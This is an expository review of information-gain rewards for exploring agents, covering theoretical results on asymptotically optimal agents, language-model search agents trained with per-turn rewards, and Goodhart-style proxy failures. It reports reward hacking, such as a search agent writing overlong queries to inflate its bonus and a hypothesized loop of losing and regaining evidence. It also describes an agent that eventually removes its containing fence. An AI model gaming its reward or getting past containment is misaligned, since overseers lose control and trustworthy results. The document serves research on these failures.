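Agents that maximise reward also have to explore. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what follows if a designer wants a guarantee that this exploration will eventually succeed. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable world, its expected future reward approaches the best it could achieve from its current position. The strong version requires the gap to shrink to zero, while the weak version requires this only of the gap's average over time, so the agent can keep experimenting occasionally forever. This standard is lower than it sounds, because an agent stuck at the bottom of a pit can meet it by doing as well as is possible from there.

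Information gain matters here because few other known methods meet the standard. An agent that acts at random less and less often may never learn about an effect that appears only at increasingly rare moments. Cohen, Catt and Hutter review three agents. Two of them, BayesExp and Inq, explore in bursts aimed at information gain, and the third uses Thompson sampling.

The theorem requires one assumption about the true world, called No Heaven, which rules out any course of action that leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Suppose an agent in such a world keeps passing a button but stops pressing it after three tries. A second world is identical except that a fourth press brings maximal reward for the rest of time. Nothing the agent has seen distinguishes the two worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. In the second world it gives up maximal reward whenever it walks past the button, so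 it isn't asymptotically optimal there. An agent guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal must therefore press a fourth time. The same reasoning applies to every later press, and to any longer plan a computer could carry out, in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

If one of those plans destroys the agent with a probability of at least ε, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 1%, that limit is about 37% after 100 attempts and less than 1% after 500. Cohen and colleagues conclude that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. They call an agent "incapacitated" if its own destruction has become inaccessible to it. Weakly optimal agents may continue to have opportunities to reach the event, but not for a fixed share of the time.

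Incapacity of this kind isn't always bad. They note that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated for being unable to destroy itself, and a robot behind a sound fence is in a similar position. But the theorem covers every event, including the removal of the fence. If the robot keeps getting chances to remove the fence, and each has at least some fixed probability of success, it will eventually remove it.

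The theorem puts no limit on how long destruction might take. An agent that repeated a dangerous plan only at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on would still repeat it infinitely often. With a 1% risk each time, it would take 69 attempts to reach an even chance of destruction, and the 69th would come after more than 10²⁰ steps. We can therefore infer little from the theorem about a robot with a service life of ten years. The result also applies to an agent that uses Thompson sampling, so it is an objection to the guarantee, however an agent achieves it, and not to information gain in particular.

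A designer can also do without the guarantee. One of the researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tested it, although he might have been missing a great deal. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable world and maximises expected reward, can similarly give up exploring. In a simplified example, one action always gives a reward of ½, while the other gives 0 until some unknown date, which may never come, and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a 50% belief that the date will never come and discounts the future by 10% per step. Trying the second action at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If a try at step 100 fails and none has succeeded before, the agent's belief that the date will never come is 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, less than the 0.5 from the first action, so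 the agent stops trying, possibly for good. Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider this reasonable.

But an agent that weighs risks in this way is hard to build. *Computational complexity of RL with traps* notes that efficient algorithms can approach this ideal when there are no traps, and describes the case with traps as an open problem.

### What safeguards need to know

A natural response is to penalise destruction. In the button example, subtracting 2 bits whenever the robot ends up in the sealed room lowers the score for pressing last from 3.7 to 2.7, so the planner takes ten safe steps for 3 bits instead. Any penalty above 1.4 bits has this effect. The table shows the choice at the last step, where a safe step is worth 0.3 bits.

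| Believed chance of a trap | Bits from pressing | Score after the 2-bit cost | Choice without the cost | Choice with the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.14 | 0.10 | Safe step | Safe step |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.32 | Press | Press |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | Press | Safe step |
| 80% | 0.72 | −0.88 | Press | Safe step |

The penalty makes the planner treat an 80% risk differently from a 20% risk, which it would not do if it maximised information gain alone. This works only if the planner's estimate of the risk is about right. A planner that believes the chance is 20% when it is really 50% presses despite the penalty. The designer also has to set the penalty, in bits, for losing a robot or injuring a bystander. An infinite penalty avoids that decision but prevents the planner from doing anything that carries even a slight risk.

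A constraint avoids the need to decide how heavily to penalise irreversible harm. Cohen and colleagues list methods that allow only actions from which the agent can probably return. A rule that required a 99% chance of return would forbid pressing the button at the last step as well as the first. Applying the rule requires knowing that probability before the agent has tried the action, and the agent can't safely learn it by experiment. Other methods train a second policy to bring the agent back to its starting state, or measure whether it can still reach the states it could have reached from some baseline. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues point out in *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) that finding the baseline requires a known causal model of the world.

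Their own method learns irreversibility from experience. They train a function h of the agent's state to rise over time while another policy, usually a random one, is in control. Breaking a vase then raises h, because random behaviour rarely mends one. The agent's reward becomes

r − c · max(h(s′) − h(s), 0)

where s′ follows s and c sets the size of the penalty. Breaking a hundred vases raises h about a hundred times as much as breaking one.

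The penalty depends on the policy that supplied the data. Rahaman and colleagues give the example of a craftsman who repairs pottery, whose behaviour could teach the function that vases tend to become whole. They use a random policy to avoid this, but it explores complicated worlds poorly. It also has to break some vases to supply the data, which is acceptable in a simulator but may not be on a real robot. Some irreversible changes are also harmless or desirable. In Breakout, the bricks disappear permanently, so the penalty would discourage the agent from clearing the wall.

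Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent called Mentee that keeps information gain but doesn't let it choose the actions. Mentee explores only by handing control to a mentor. Expected information gain, about both the world and the mentor's behaviour, determines how often it does so. The probability of deferring at a given step is

β = Σ 1/(m²(m + 1)) · min(1, ηV(m, k)/m)

summed over every length m of a period with the mentor and every k from 0 to m − 1. V(m, k) is the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps with the mentor, and η is a constant. The fractions add up to 1, so β can't exceed 1. When it isn't deferring, Mentee maximises expected reward.

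Mentee's initial beliefs have finite entropy, so it can't keep gaining information forever, and β falls to zero. It eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, provided that its initial beliefs include the true world and the mentor's true policy, and that it doesn't plan further and further ahead over time. This guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality, but it doesn't require the agent to try everything.

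Cohen, Catt and Hutter tested Mentee on a 10 by 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that subtracted 30 points at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than BayesExp, Inq, Thompson sampling and the mentor itself, and it deferred to the mentor in about 7% of steps. BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling, which are asymptotically optimal, kept exploring until they fell into traps.

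The comparison gives Mentee access to a mentor with a complete list of the traps, which the other agents lacked. In practice, the designer would need a mentor who reliably avoids the dangers, but the mentor would not have to explain them. A mentor who only vetoes dangerous actions has to recognise each one. Cohen, Catt and Hutter expect people to avoid some dangerous sequences of actions because the sequences are complicated and unfamiliar, without knowing that they are dangerous. Mentee's exploration benefits from this avoidance. But when Mentee acts on its own, it can still generalise badly from what it has seen and enter a trap while pursuing reward.

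## Language-model agents rewarded for information at each turn

Language models can also learn to gather information before they act. Given a question, a search agent writes a query, reads the results, and then either searches again or answers. Developers usually train such agents on questions with known answers and reward them for correct final answers. Since 2025, several research groups have added a reward for the information gained from each search, measured by how much the search raises the model's probability of the correct answer.

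### Weak feedback from the final answer

Many of these agents learn through group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model attempts the same question several times, and each attempt i receives a reward Rᵢ for its answer. GRPO then computes the attempt's advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes every token (a word or part of a word) in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If one of five attempts scores 1 and the others score 0, the successful attempt has an advantage of 2 and each of the others has −0.5. All the tokens in an attempt share the same advantage, so training also reinforces any useless queries in the successful attempt. If all five attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

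*IG-Search* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the agent has to name the director of the film that won Best Picture for 1994. In one attempt, the agent searched for that year's winner and found a page naming the director, Robert Zemeckis, but then answered with a producer's name. In another, it searched for "best picture movies" and learned almost nothing. Both answers were wrong, so GRPO treated the two searches alike. In the first step of training, all attempts failed on about 58% of questions, and by step 200 this still happened on 10%.

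*CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) describes a more severe breakdown. A small model had to choose which documents to read before answering. Dou scored its answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Trained with a reward for the final answer alone, the model reached an F1 of 0.430 after 50 steps, but by step 150 every output broke the required format. All attempts then received the same penalty of −2, so the advantages were zero and the model could not recover. Each group contained only two attempts, which makes ties common, and Dou acknowledges that larger groups might avoid the collapse.

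### The rise in the correct answer's probability

The basic per-turn reward is

gₜ = log p(a* | history up to turn t) − log p(a* | history up to turn t − 1)

where a* is the correct answer and p is the probability that a language model gives to it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A search that raises the answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.5 earns log 2.5, or 0.92 nats.

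This measure differs from a fall in entropy because an agent that becomes sure of a wrong answer reduces its entropy but receives a negative reward. The two measures agree on average if the model's probabilities are accurate, because the expected value of gₜ then equals the expected information gain about the answer. Unlike plain information gain, the reward also ignores facts that have no bearing on the answer. But computing it requires the correct answer, so developers can use it only in training.

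Liang and colleagues compare the documents that the agent found with random ones instead of with the previous turn:

Gₜ = log p(a* | real documents) − average of log p(a* | random documents)

The random documents come from searches for other questions, and everything before them stays the same. Averaging the log-probability over the answer's tokens makes long and short answers comparable.

One of their examples asks for the father of the father of modern experimental psychology. The agent searches for "father of modern experimental psychology" and finds a page about Wilhelm Wundt, which also names his father, Maximilian. The correct answer has a log-probability of −2.07 per token with this page and −3.59 with random documents instead, a gain of 1.52 nats. This raises the typical probability of each token from about 3% to 13%. The agent then searches for "Wilhelm Wundt father" and finds a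 page that confirms the name. The log-probability is now −0.41, compared with −1.15 if random documents replace only the second page, so the gain from the second search is 0.74 nats.

A reward for the change since the previous turn would give the second search 1.66 nats (from −2.07 to −0.41). More than half of that rise occurs even with random documents, so it presumably comes from the agent's reasoning and query. Liang and colleagues object to this reward because it mixes the effect of the agent's own words with that of the evidence it finds.

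They add the gain only to the advantages of the tokens in the query:

A′ = A + αG / n

Here n is the number of tokens in the query and α is 0.3. If the first query has five tokens, each token's advantage rises by 0.3 × 1.52 / 5 = 0.09. The increase applies even if every attempt at the question fails, so the agent can still learn which queries were better.

### Five uses of the gain

Wang and colleagues introduced IGPO in 2025, and most later methods build on it or are compared with it. It rewards the last turn for the final answer and each earlier turn for the change since the previous turn. Liang and colleagues describe this change as a difference in log-probability, while *A²TGPO* (2026) describes it as a difference in probability. Either way, the signed gains over an attempt add up to the overall change.

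| Method | What the gain guides | How the method processes gains | Protection against shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGPO | Each turn of the agent | Keeps the sign; credits a turn with later rewards too | Losses cancel gains |
| IG-Search | The words of each query | Ignores small gains, cuts losses to a tenth, compresses large gains | Random documents for comparison; division by query length |
| CIGPO | Each choice of document | Keeps the sign; normalises gains separately from answer scores | A frozen model supplies the probabilities |
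| SIGHT | Which attempts to branch, and which hints to give | Compares each gain with two thresholds | Gain is not a reward; a hint discourages repeated queries |
| Dr. Free | The model that writes practice questions | Drops losses and limits the reward to 3 | Comparison with the best available shortcut |

CIGPO measures how much each document raises the answer's probability according to a frozen copy of the original model. Its formula includes only the question and the documents read so far, so the agent can't raise its reward by writing a guess into its reasoning. Because the copy is frozen, training the agent can't shift the copy's probabilities either. IGPO and IG-Search take the probabilities from the model being trained, so the measured gains could in principle grow because the model had become less confident without documents. However, Liang and colleagues found that the share of searches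 returning the correct answer also grew during training, which suggests that the queries really improved.

In *SIGHT*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the gain to guide the agent during training. If it is below 0, they insert a hint telling the agent to work out what is missing. If it is above 0.5, they copy the attempt so far into a new branch, where the agent continues with a hint that it has found critical information. They do not train the model to write the hints. The reward depends mainly on the final answer. A search that precedes an at least partly correct answer earns an extra 0.1, and the agent receives a consolation reward of 0.2 if it noted the correct answer but failed to give it.

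Dr. Free applies the gain to a different model. One model writes practice questions and another learns to answer them by searching, with a reward only for correct answers. The writer should produce questions that require several documents. Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Free*, score each question by

g = log p(a* | all documents) − max over shortcuts of log p(a* | shortcut)

The shortcuts are to answer from memory, from the starting document, from a single search, or from any one supporting document. If the answer has a probability of 0.6 with all the documents and 0.3 with the best shortcut, g is log 2, or 0.69. If one document alone also gives 0.6, the question gets no reward. The formula doesn't cover every pair of documents, so a question meant to need three could still get a reward when two are enough.

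### Results against training on answers alone

The strongest evidence that the per-turn reward helps comes from IG-Search. Liang and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters and tested it on seven sets of questions. On average, 43.0% of its answers matched the correct one exactly, compared with 40.3% when they removed the information reward. The improvement over an earlier method, AutoRefine, was statistically significant across three training runs per method, and ranged from 2.1 to 3.5 percentage points across four model sizes from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. However, AutoRefine also rewards the agent for noting the correct answer in its summaries. Search-R1, which rewards only final answers, scored 31.2%, so most of IG-Search's improvement over outcome-only training remained when the information reward was removed.

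SIGHT scored 37.3% on exact match, against 32.4% for Search-R1 on the same questions, and used 1.71 searches per question instead of 2.18. Without the gain-guided branching, SIGHT still scored 36.4%. The branching reduced the number of searches per question from 2.07 to 1.71, but it seems to account for only a small part of SIGHT's lead in exact match.

CIGPO reached an F1 of 0.518, compared with 0.430 for the best version trained on answers alone. Dou ran each method only once and did not test the parts of CIGPO separately. Dou thinks any varied reward for intermediate turns might prevent the collapse, so the result doesn't show that information in particular was responsible. Liang and colleagues also report an average F1 of 0.518 for IG-Search and quote 0.489 for IGPO, but the two methods used different search engines, training data and turn limits.

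Across five base models, Dr. Free scored 1.7 to 9.5 percentage points higher in exact match than Dr. Zero, an earlier method, on questions that need several documents. Dr. Zero rewards the question writer for difficulty, measured by how often the searcher succeeds. Both methods train the searcher on final answers, so this result supports using information gain to choose practice questions but provides no evidence about rewarding individual searches for it.

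Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization*, devote more of their training budget to unfinished attempts with high information gains. They report improvements in accuracy of 2.9% and 1.8% over the strongest rival method at two model sizes. To support this approach, they show that successful attempts during IGPO training had much larger cumulative information gains than failed ones. This correlation is encouraging, but it might weaken once training selects strongly for high information gains.

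### Losing and regaining evidence

Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.2 before the agent searches. The first search raises the probability to 0.5. The second returns documents that favour a rival answer, so the probability falls back to 0.2, and the third raises it to 0.5 again. The total reward depends on how the designer treats the drop in probability.

| Search | Answer's probability | Signed gain | Losses dropped | Losses cut to a tenth |
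|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 → 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Second | 0.5 → 0.2 | −0.92 | 0 | −0.09 |
| Third | 0.2 → 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Total | 0.2 → 0.5 | 0.92 | 1.83 | 1.74 |

With signed gains, the agent earns the same as if it had stopped after the first search, because the sum telescopes as in Mittal and Gupta's signed compression progress. If the designer ignores losses, going round the loop doubles the reward without leaving the agent better informed. IG-Search cuts losses to a tenth, which leaves almost all of that incentive in place.

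In the table, gains are changes between turns, whereas IG-Search compares real documents with random ones. An agent that retrieved the same page twice would earn little the second time, because the first copy would still be in its context. To exploit IG-Search, it would have to find documents that confuse it and then others that clear up the confusion. With a limit of five searches per question, it could do this at most twice. Neither Liang and colleagues nor Dou reports an agent that learned to do this, so it remains a possible failure.

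Dr. Free can drop losses without creating this problem because it scores each question only once, so the writer has no sequence of gains and losses to exploit. *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the loop by rewarding only the best search in an attempt, measured by how much its results overlap with the correct answer. Finding the same evidence again therefore adds nothing to the reward.

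### Credit for one turn at a time

Signed gains remove the reward for the loop, but the agent can still learn the wrong first step if each turn receives credit only for its own gain. IGPO passes later rewards back to earlier turns. CIGPO doesn't, so its training favours the document that immediately raises the answer's probability the most, much like the one-step rule.

For example, suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.1 and the agent can read two documents before answering. In one attempt, it first reads a document that mentions a person but leaves the answer's probability unchanged. It uses the person's name to choose the next document, which raises the probability to 0.8. In the other, it first reads a document that raises the probability to 0.2 and then one that raises it to 0.3.

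| Attempt | First gain | Second gain | Sum of gains | Normalised credit for the first document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 0 | 2.08 | 2.08 | −1.02 |
| Quick gain first | 0.69 | 0.41 | 1.10 | −0.13 |

CIGPO calculates the last column by subtracting the average of all four gains from each gain and dividing by their standard deviation. Training then discourages the document that led to the answer much more strongly than the one that led nowhere. If the first document also received credit for the second gain, training would favour the better attempt.

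IG-Search reduces this problem by giving every token in an attempt the advantage from the final answer and adding the query's own gain. When all attempts in a group fail, however, the advantage from the final answer is zero and only the query's gain is left.

Nobody has measured how much CIGPO loses in this way, since Dou did not train a version that adds later gains to earlier turns. In one reported failure that looks similar, the agent was asked which government position an actress had held. It read the same document about her twice and answered "Actress", without ever finding a document about the position, although Dou attributes this to incomplete reasoning in general. The problem may be uncommon. In IG-Search, the first search for a question that needs several documents gained 0.91 nats on average, the second 0.68 and the third 0.31, so useful first searches usually bring an immediate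 gain.

### Failures that appeared in training

Liang and colleagues removed or changed parts of IG-Search one at a time. They trained each altered version only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

| Version of IG-Search | Average exact match |
|---|---|
| Full method | 43.0% |
| Large gains left uncompressed | 42.0% |
| Small gains and losses counted | 41.6% |
| Reward not divided by query length | 40.8% |
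| No information reward | 40.3% |
| Losses counted in full | 39.1% |

The agent wrote abnormally long queries when its reward was not divided by query length. Every token in a query received the full bonus. With a gain of 1.5 nats, that bonus was 0.45 per token, so a 10-token query earned 4.5 and a 40-token query earned 18. The extra words raised the reward but made the searches worse. This is a clear case of reward hacking, though the fault lies in how the method assigned the gain to tokens.

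Counting losses in full caused the opposite problem, as the agent learned to search less. Searches per question fell towards 1.0, whereas they settled at about 1.85 in the full method. Accuracy was even lower than without any information reward. Liang and colleagues explain that a few very bad early queries dominated some training batches and taught the model to avoid searching.

This makes losses difficult to handle. Dropping them could reward an agent for losing and regaining evidence, but counting them in full discouraged the agent from searching at all. Dropping them also did worse than cutting them to a tenth, because it left bad queries unpenalised. These results show that counting losses in full, though a safeguard in theory, can hurt learning when the gains are noisy. They don't show that signed changes between turns would fail in the same way, since IG-Search's gains don't telescope.

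A sensible query can have a negative gain. In one example, the model could already answer that the Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889. A search returned a relevant page that also mentioned 1887, which made the model slightly less confident in the correct answer than random documents did, so the query's gain was −0.24. IG-Search treats gains and losses of less than 0.5 as zero to avoid penalising such queries.

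CIGPO is a less clear example of falling accuracy. Between steps 100 and 200, its F1 rose from 0.432 to 0.518, but exact match fell from 24.2% to 15.0%. The share of outputs that broke the required format grew from 4.4% to 12.3%, nearly always because they contained no answer. Dou's average score, which includes a penalty for these outputs, fell from 0.344 to 0.272. The weight on information rose from 0.2 to 0.3 over the same steps, which may have drawn the model's learning away from giving a proper answer.

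Other explanations for the decline are just as plausible. F1 gives partial credit to answers with extra or missing words, and Dou suggests that this led the model away from the exact wording. Exact match was also zero at step 50, although 42% of the answers had an F1 above 0.5, so exact match seems to depend heavily on phrasing. With a single training run, we can't tell whether the information reward caused the decline.

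Dou's results show that an agent can collect information without completing the task. Attempts that broke the format had an average total gain of 2.97 nats, compared with 2.10 for wrong answers in the correct format and 4.06 for correct answers. The higher gain in correct attempts may partly reflect easier questions. Dou proposes withholding the gain from malformed turns in future.

The reported search counts show little sign of excess. IG-Search averaged 1.3 searches to AutoRefine's 2.0 on questions that need one document, and 2.4 to AutoRefine's 2.3 on questions that need several. SIGHT searched less than its closest rivals.

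Qian and colleagues found leaked answers when they examined Dr. Zero. In two reproductions, the question writer produced more than 80% of its supposedly multi-document questions without searching, and for most questions the answer was already in the starting document. Dr. Zero's reward measures difficulty, so this is a failure of a different proxy from information gain. Because of these leaks, Dr. Free checks whether the starting document gives a shortcut to the answer, and requires that questions not reveal their answers.

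### Agents that question users

An agent can also gain information by asking the user what they want. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, built the benchmark VagueBench from 4,930 real requests to a commercial assistant. They removed details from each request to produce vague versions. For example, a request for a five-point summary of an article's economic implications became "Help me work on this article". A simulated user knows the full request and reveals a missing detail only if the model asks about it. The seven models they tested began by asking a question in fewer than 11% of the vague cases.

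Their training method, DialogGRPO, maps out possible conversations in advance and gives each question a reward with two parts:

R = α · min(new details, limit) + average over continuations of (answer quality − λ · turns)

The first part rewards the details that the question reveals immediately. The second rewards how well the final answer covers the user's needs, minus a penalty for each turn. Zhang and colleagues added the second part because the immediate gain does not account for later consequences. If α is 0.1, a question that reveals two details but leads to an average later value of 0.5 scores 0.7, while one that reveals a single detail but leads to an average of 0.8 scores 0.9.

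They then trained versions with only one of the two parts. Coverage measures how well the final answer matches the full request, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Reward | Coverage, vague goal | Details per turn, vague goal | Coverage, vague goal and details | Details per turn, vague goal and details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Immediate gain only | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
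| Lookahead only | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

With the immediate gain alone, the model collected details almost as fast but gave clearly worse answers. This is close to direct evidence that a model can gain information without getting closer to the goal. But the lookahead part includes answer quality as well as a longer horizon, so removing it changes both what the model aims for and how far ahead it looks, and the experiment doesn't show which of the two matters. The immediate gain also has some value, since coverage was best with both parts.

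Such agents risk asking unnecessary questions. Uncertainty of Thoughts, which plans questions to reduce uncertainty, asked questions in 56.4% of cases where users had already given all the necessary details, only slightly less often than for vague requests (about 60%). On the complete requests, its coverage was 0.48, compared with 0.58 for the same model without the method. DialogGRPO asked questions in only 5.2% of these cases and had a coverage of 0.74. However, the simulated user always cooperates, and Zhang and colleagues expect their results to be an upper limit on performance with real people.

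*InfoPO* (2026) rewards a question according to how much the user's reply changes the agent's next action, compared with a version of the conversation that hides the reply. This measure doesn't require a known correct answer, but a reply can change what the agent does without improving the outcome. *InfoPO* therefore combines this information reward with a reward for completing the task, and relies more on the information reward when task rewards vary too little to guide learning. Mo and colleagues discourage needless questions directly, with a penalty of 0.5 whenever the agent chooses the wrong kind of response, such as asking for clarification when it should answer.

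Designers also have to prevent a single broad question from collecting all the information. *Loose LIPS Sink Ships* points out that in Battleship, asking for the top-left corner of a ship can gain far more than 1 bit because the question has many possible answers. Grand and colleagues allowed only yes/no answers so that players could not ask for the coordinates of every ship. DialogGRPO's limit on new details has a similar effect, since a question that draws out a long list earns no more immediate reward than one that reaches the limit.

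Researchers can also measure questions and moves separately in Battleship. In Grand and colleagues' experiments, better questions barely improved the weaker models' shots, so rewarding only the questions would probably have done little to help those models hit ships.

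## How these failures compare with other proxy failures

Proxies failed in similar ways long before curiosity-driven agents existed. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four kinds of failure (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial) that often occur together. Some of the exploration failures fit these categories well, while others fit only if we broaden the definitions.

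### The four kinds of Goodhart effect

In a regressional effect, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so an option with a very high score usually owes part of it to luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. For independent, normally distributed goal and noise with averages of zero, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the true result to expect from a score of m as

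m · Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(noise))

If the noise has three times the variance of the goal, a score of 4 predicts a true result of 1, and a score of 8 predicts 2. The gap between the score and the true result grows, but the predicted result still rises, so this kind of noise can't by itself make optimisation harmful.

Prediction error fits the regressional pattern, because an agent that seeks large errors partly selects noise. But the regressional formula understates the problem for a noisy television, where the highest score can belong to the observation the agent learns least from. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a similar situation. If extreme errors in the proxy are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the top-scoring options.

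An extremal effect occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy to values at which its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. The relationship between wind speed and height, for example, changes above the atmospheric boundary layer. Odour search is a good example of an extremal effect, since lower entropy generally means a shorter search, but not once entropy has reached zero. The robot with the button is another, because maximising information keeps it intact only until the safe steps run out.

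Causal effects arise because an action can raise a measure without raising the goal, even if the two usually go together. The simplest example is a teacher who changes the grades, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation. An agent that holds the television's remote control does much the same by changing channels to create prediction errors. Information usually helps a creature eat because it can then go to the food, but the ring-world creature gains information by standing beside the food without taking that last step. This example fits less closely because the creature's information, unlike the changed grades, is accurate and would be useful if the creature acted on it.

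Adversarial effects involve a second agent with goals of its own. In a story from colonial India, which may not be true, the British authorities paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. A search agent would be doing something similar if it lost evidence in order to earn a reward for finding it again. The overlong queries in IG-Search are a real case. Liang and colleagues wanted to reward useful searches, but query length also affected the total bonus, and the model learned to write overlong queries. By Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, an incentive and an overlooked cause of the measure are enough for a cobra effect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reserves "adversarial" for a model that actively manipulates the proxy, and nothing in the IG-Search results suggests that the model did this.

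The example of the eight diseases fits worst. The useless bit from test P isn't random, the doctor hasn't reached any extreme, and there is no second agent. Manheim and Garrabrant discuss measures with several causes, only some of which matter to the goal, and treat the rest as extra noise. But "noise" seems the wrong word for the bit from P, because the doctor can calculate in advance that it gives no information about the treatment.

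### What goes wrong in the objective

For choosing a repair, it is more useful to sort the cases by the fault in what the agent maximises.

| What goes wrong | Examples | Repair | Effect of planning further ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The measured quantity is not information gain | Prediction error and the noisy television | Estimate the gain itself, subtract noise or reward learning progress | None |
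| The information concerns the wrong variable | Disease instead of treatment; parameters instead of predictions | Edge cutting, EPIG or information-directed sampling | None |
| The goal needs an action that yields no bits | The last of the eight boxes; the "lost" odour searcher | Add distance, capture or a cost per step to the objective | None |
| The rule looks one step ahead | Odour search along a line; the document that only names a person | Plan further ahead or credit a step with later gains | Removes this part of the loss |
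| The same gain can be collected twice | Clipped learning progress; evidence lost and found again | Subtract losses in full or count only the best result so far | Can make it worse |
| Harm is not counted | The button; robots sent into known hazards | A penalty, a constraint or a mentor | Postpones the harm |

The ring world is a milder case of the failure in the third row, because jumping to the food's last site still yields some information, though fewer bits than landing beside it. Some cases belong in two rows. The television, for example, belongs in the first row when it shows static and in the second when it plays a recorded series.

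The repairs also differ in whether the designer has to describe the goal. Better estimates, longer plans and signed gains work without a description. The repairs in the other three rows need one, such as the distance to the source, the right treatment for each disease or the price of a lost robot. A designer who chose information gain to avoid specifying the goal can therefore repair only half of the failures in the table without specifying it.

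### A geometric account of rise and fall

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why a proxy reward can first help and then hurt. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure η(s, a), which is how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The expected total reward is then a simple weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ η(s, a) · R(s, a)

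Geometrically, the possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and a reward function is an arrow pointing in the direction in which total reward rises fastest. The angle between two arrows, measured within the space the solid occupies, shows how much the two rewards differ. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

Training roughly follows the steepest route up the proxy. It starts inside the solid and moves along the proxy's arrow, which also raises the true reward if the two rewards' arrows are less than 90° apart. When the route hits a face of the solid, it has to turn and follow that face. The proxy still rises, but the true reward may fall.

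In a simplified two-dimensional example, a robot can spend up to ten hours surveying or delivering parcels. To the designer, an hour of surveying is worth 2 points and an hour of delivering 3. The proxy reverses these values, so surveying earns 3 points an hour and delivering earns 2.

| Stage of training | Hours surveying | Hours delivering | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
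| Reaches the ten-hour limit | 6 | 4 | 26 | 24 |
| End | 10 | 0 | 30 | 20 |

While the robot has spare hours, doing more surveying and more delivering increases both rewards. After that, each extra hour of surveying takes an hour away from delivering, and the difference between the two rewards starts to matter.

The early-stopping rule watches how fast the proxy rises for each unit of distance that the policy moves. If the designer believes that the true reward's arrow is at most an angle θ from the proxy's, training should stop as soon as

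[J₁(next policy) − J₁(current policy)] / distance < sin θ · ‖R₁‖

where J₁ is the proxy total and ‖R₁‖ the length of its arrow. Below this rate, the route has turned so far from the proxy's arrow that it would lower at least one of the rewards the designer considers possible. In the example θ is 22.6° and the threshold is 1.39. The proxy rises by 3.61 per unit on the way to the limit and by only 0.71 along it, so the rule stops at six hours of surveying and four of delivering, where the true reward peaks.

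The rule protects against the worst case, so it can stop too early and lose true reward. If an hour of surveying were really worth 3.54 points and an hour of delivering 0.69, the angle would again be 22.6°, but continuing to the end would raise the true reward from 24 to 35.4. In small simulated worlds with known rewards, Karwowski and colleagues found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments. Early stopping prevented every such fall, but across all the experiments it lost 10 to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type of world. The rule also needs a correct upper limit on the angle. If the designer sets θ too low, the result can be as bad as with no rule.

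The argument assumes a fixed reward for each action in each state, whereas information gain shrinks as the agent learns. This argument still applies to exploration if the state includes everything the agent has observed, as in Lidayan and colleagues' work, but the solid then has so many dimensions that the angle would be hard to calculate. The geometry also gives another reason why potential-based bonuses are safe. Such a bonus is perpendicular to the space that the solid occupies, as Karwowski and colleagues note in an appendix, so adding it to the true reward leaves the angle at zero.

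### The curves for learned reward models

The best measurements of rise and fall come from language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measures the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model's behaviour and the original model's. The true score R then follows one of two formulas:

Picking the best of n answers: R = d(α − βd)

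Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for instance, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5 (about 1,400 answers) and returns to its starting level at d = 5. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. They connect the two constants to Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme. Regressional effects explain why the true score rises more slowly than the proxy at first, and extremal effects are probably the main reason it later falls. In their experiments, penalising the divergence had the same effect on the true score as stopping early, although this may depend on the training settings.

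*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds similar curves in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It fits the reinforcement-learning formula to these curves, though a simple quadratic fits about as well. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as consistent across training methods and model sizes.

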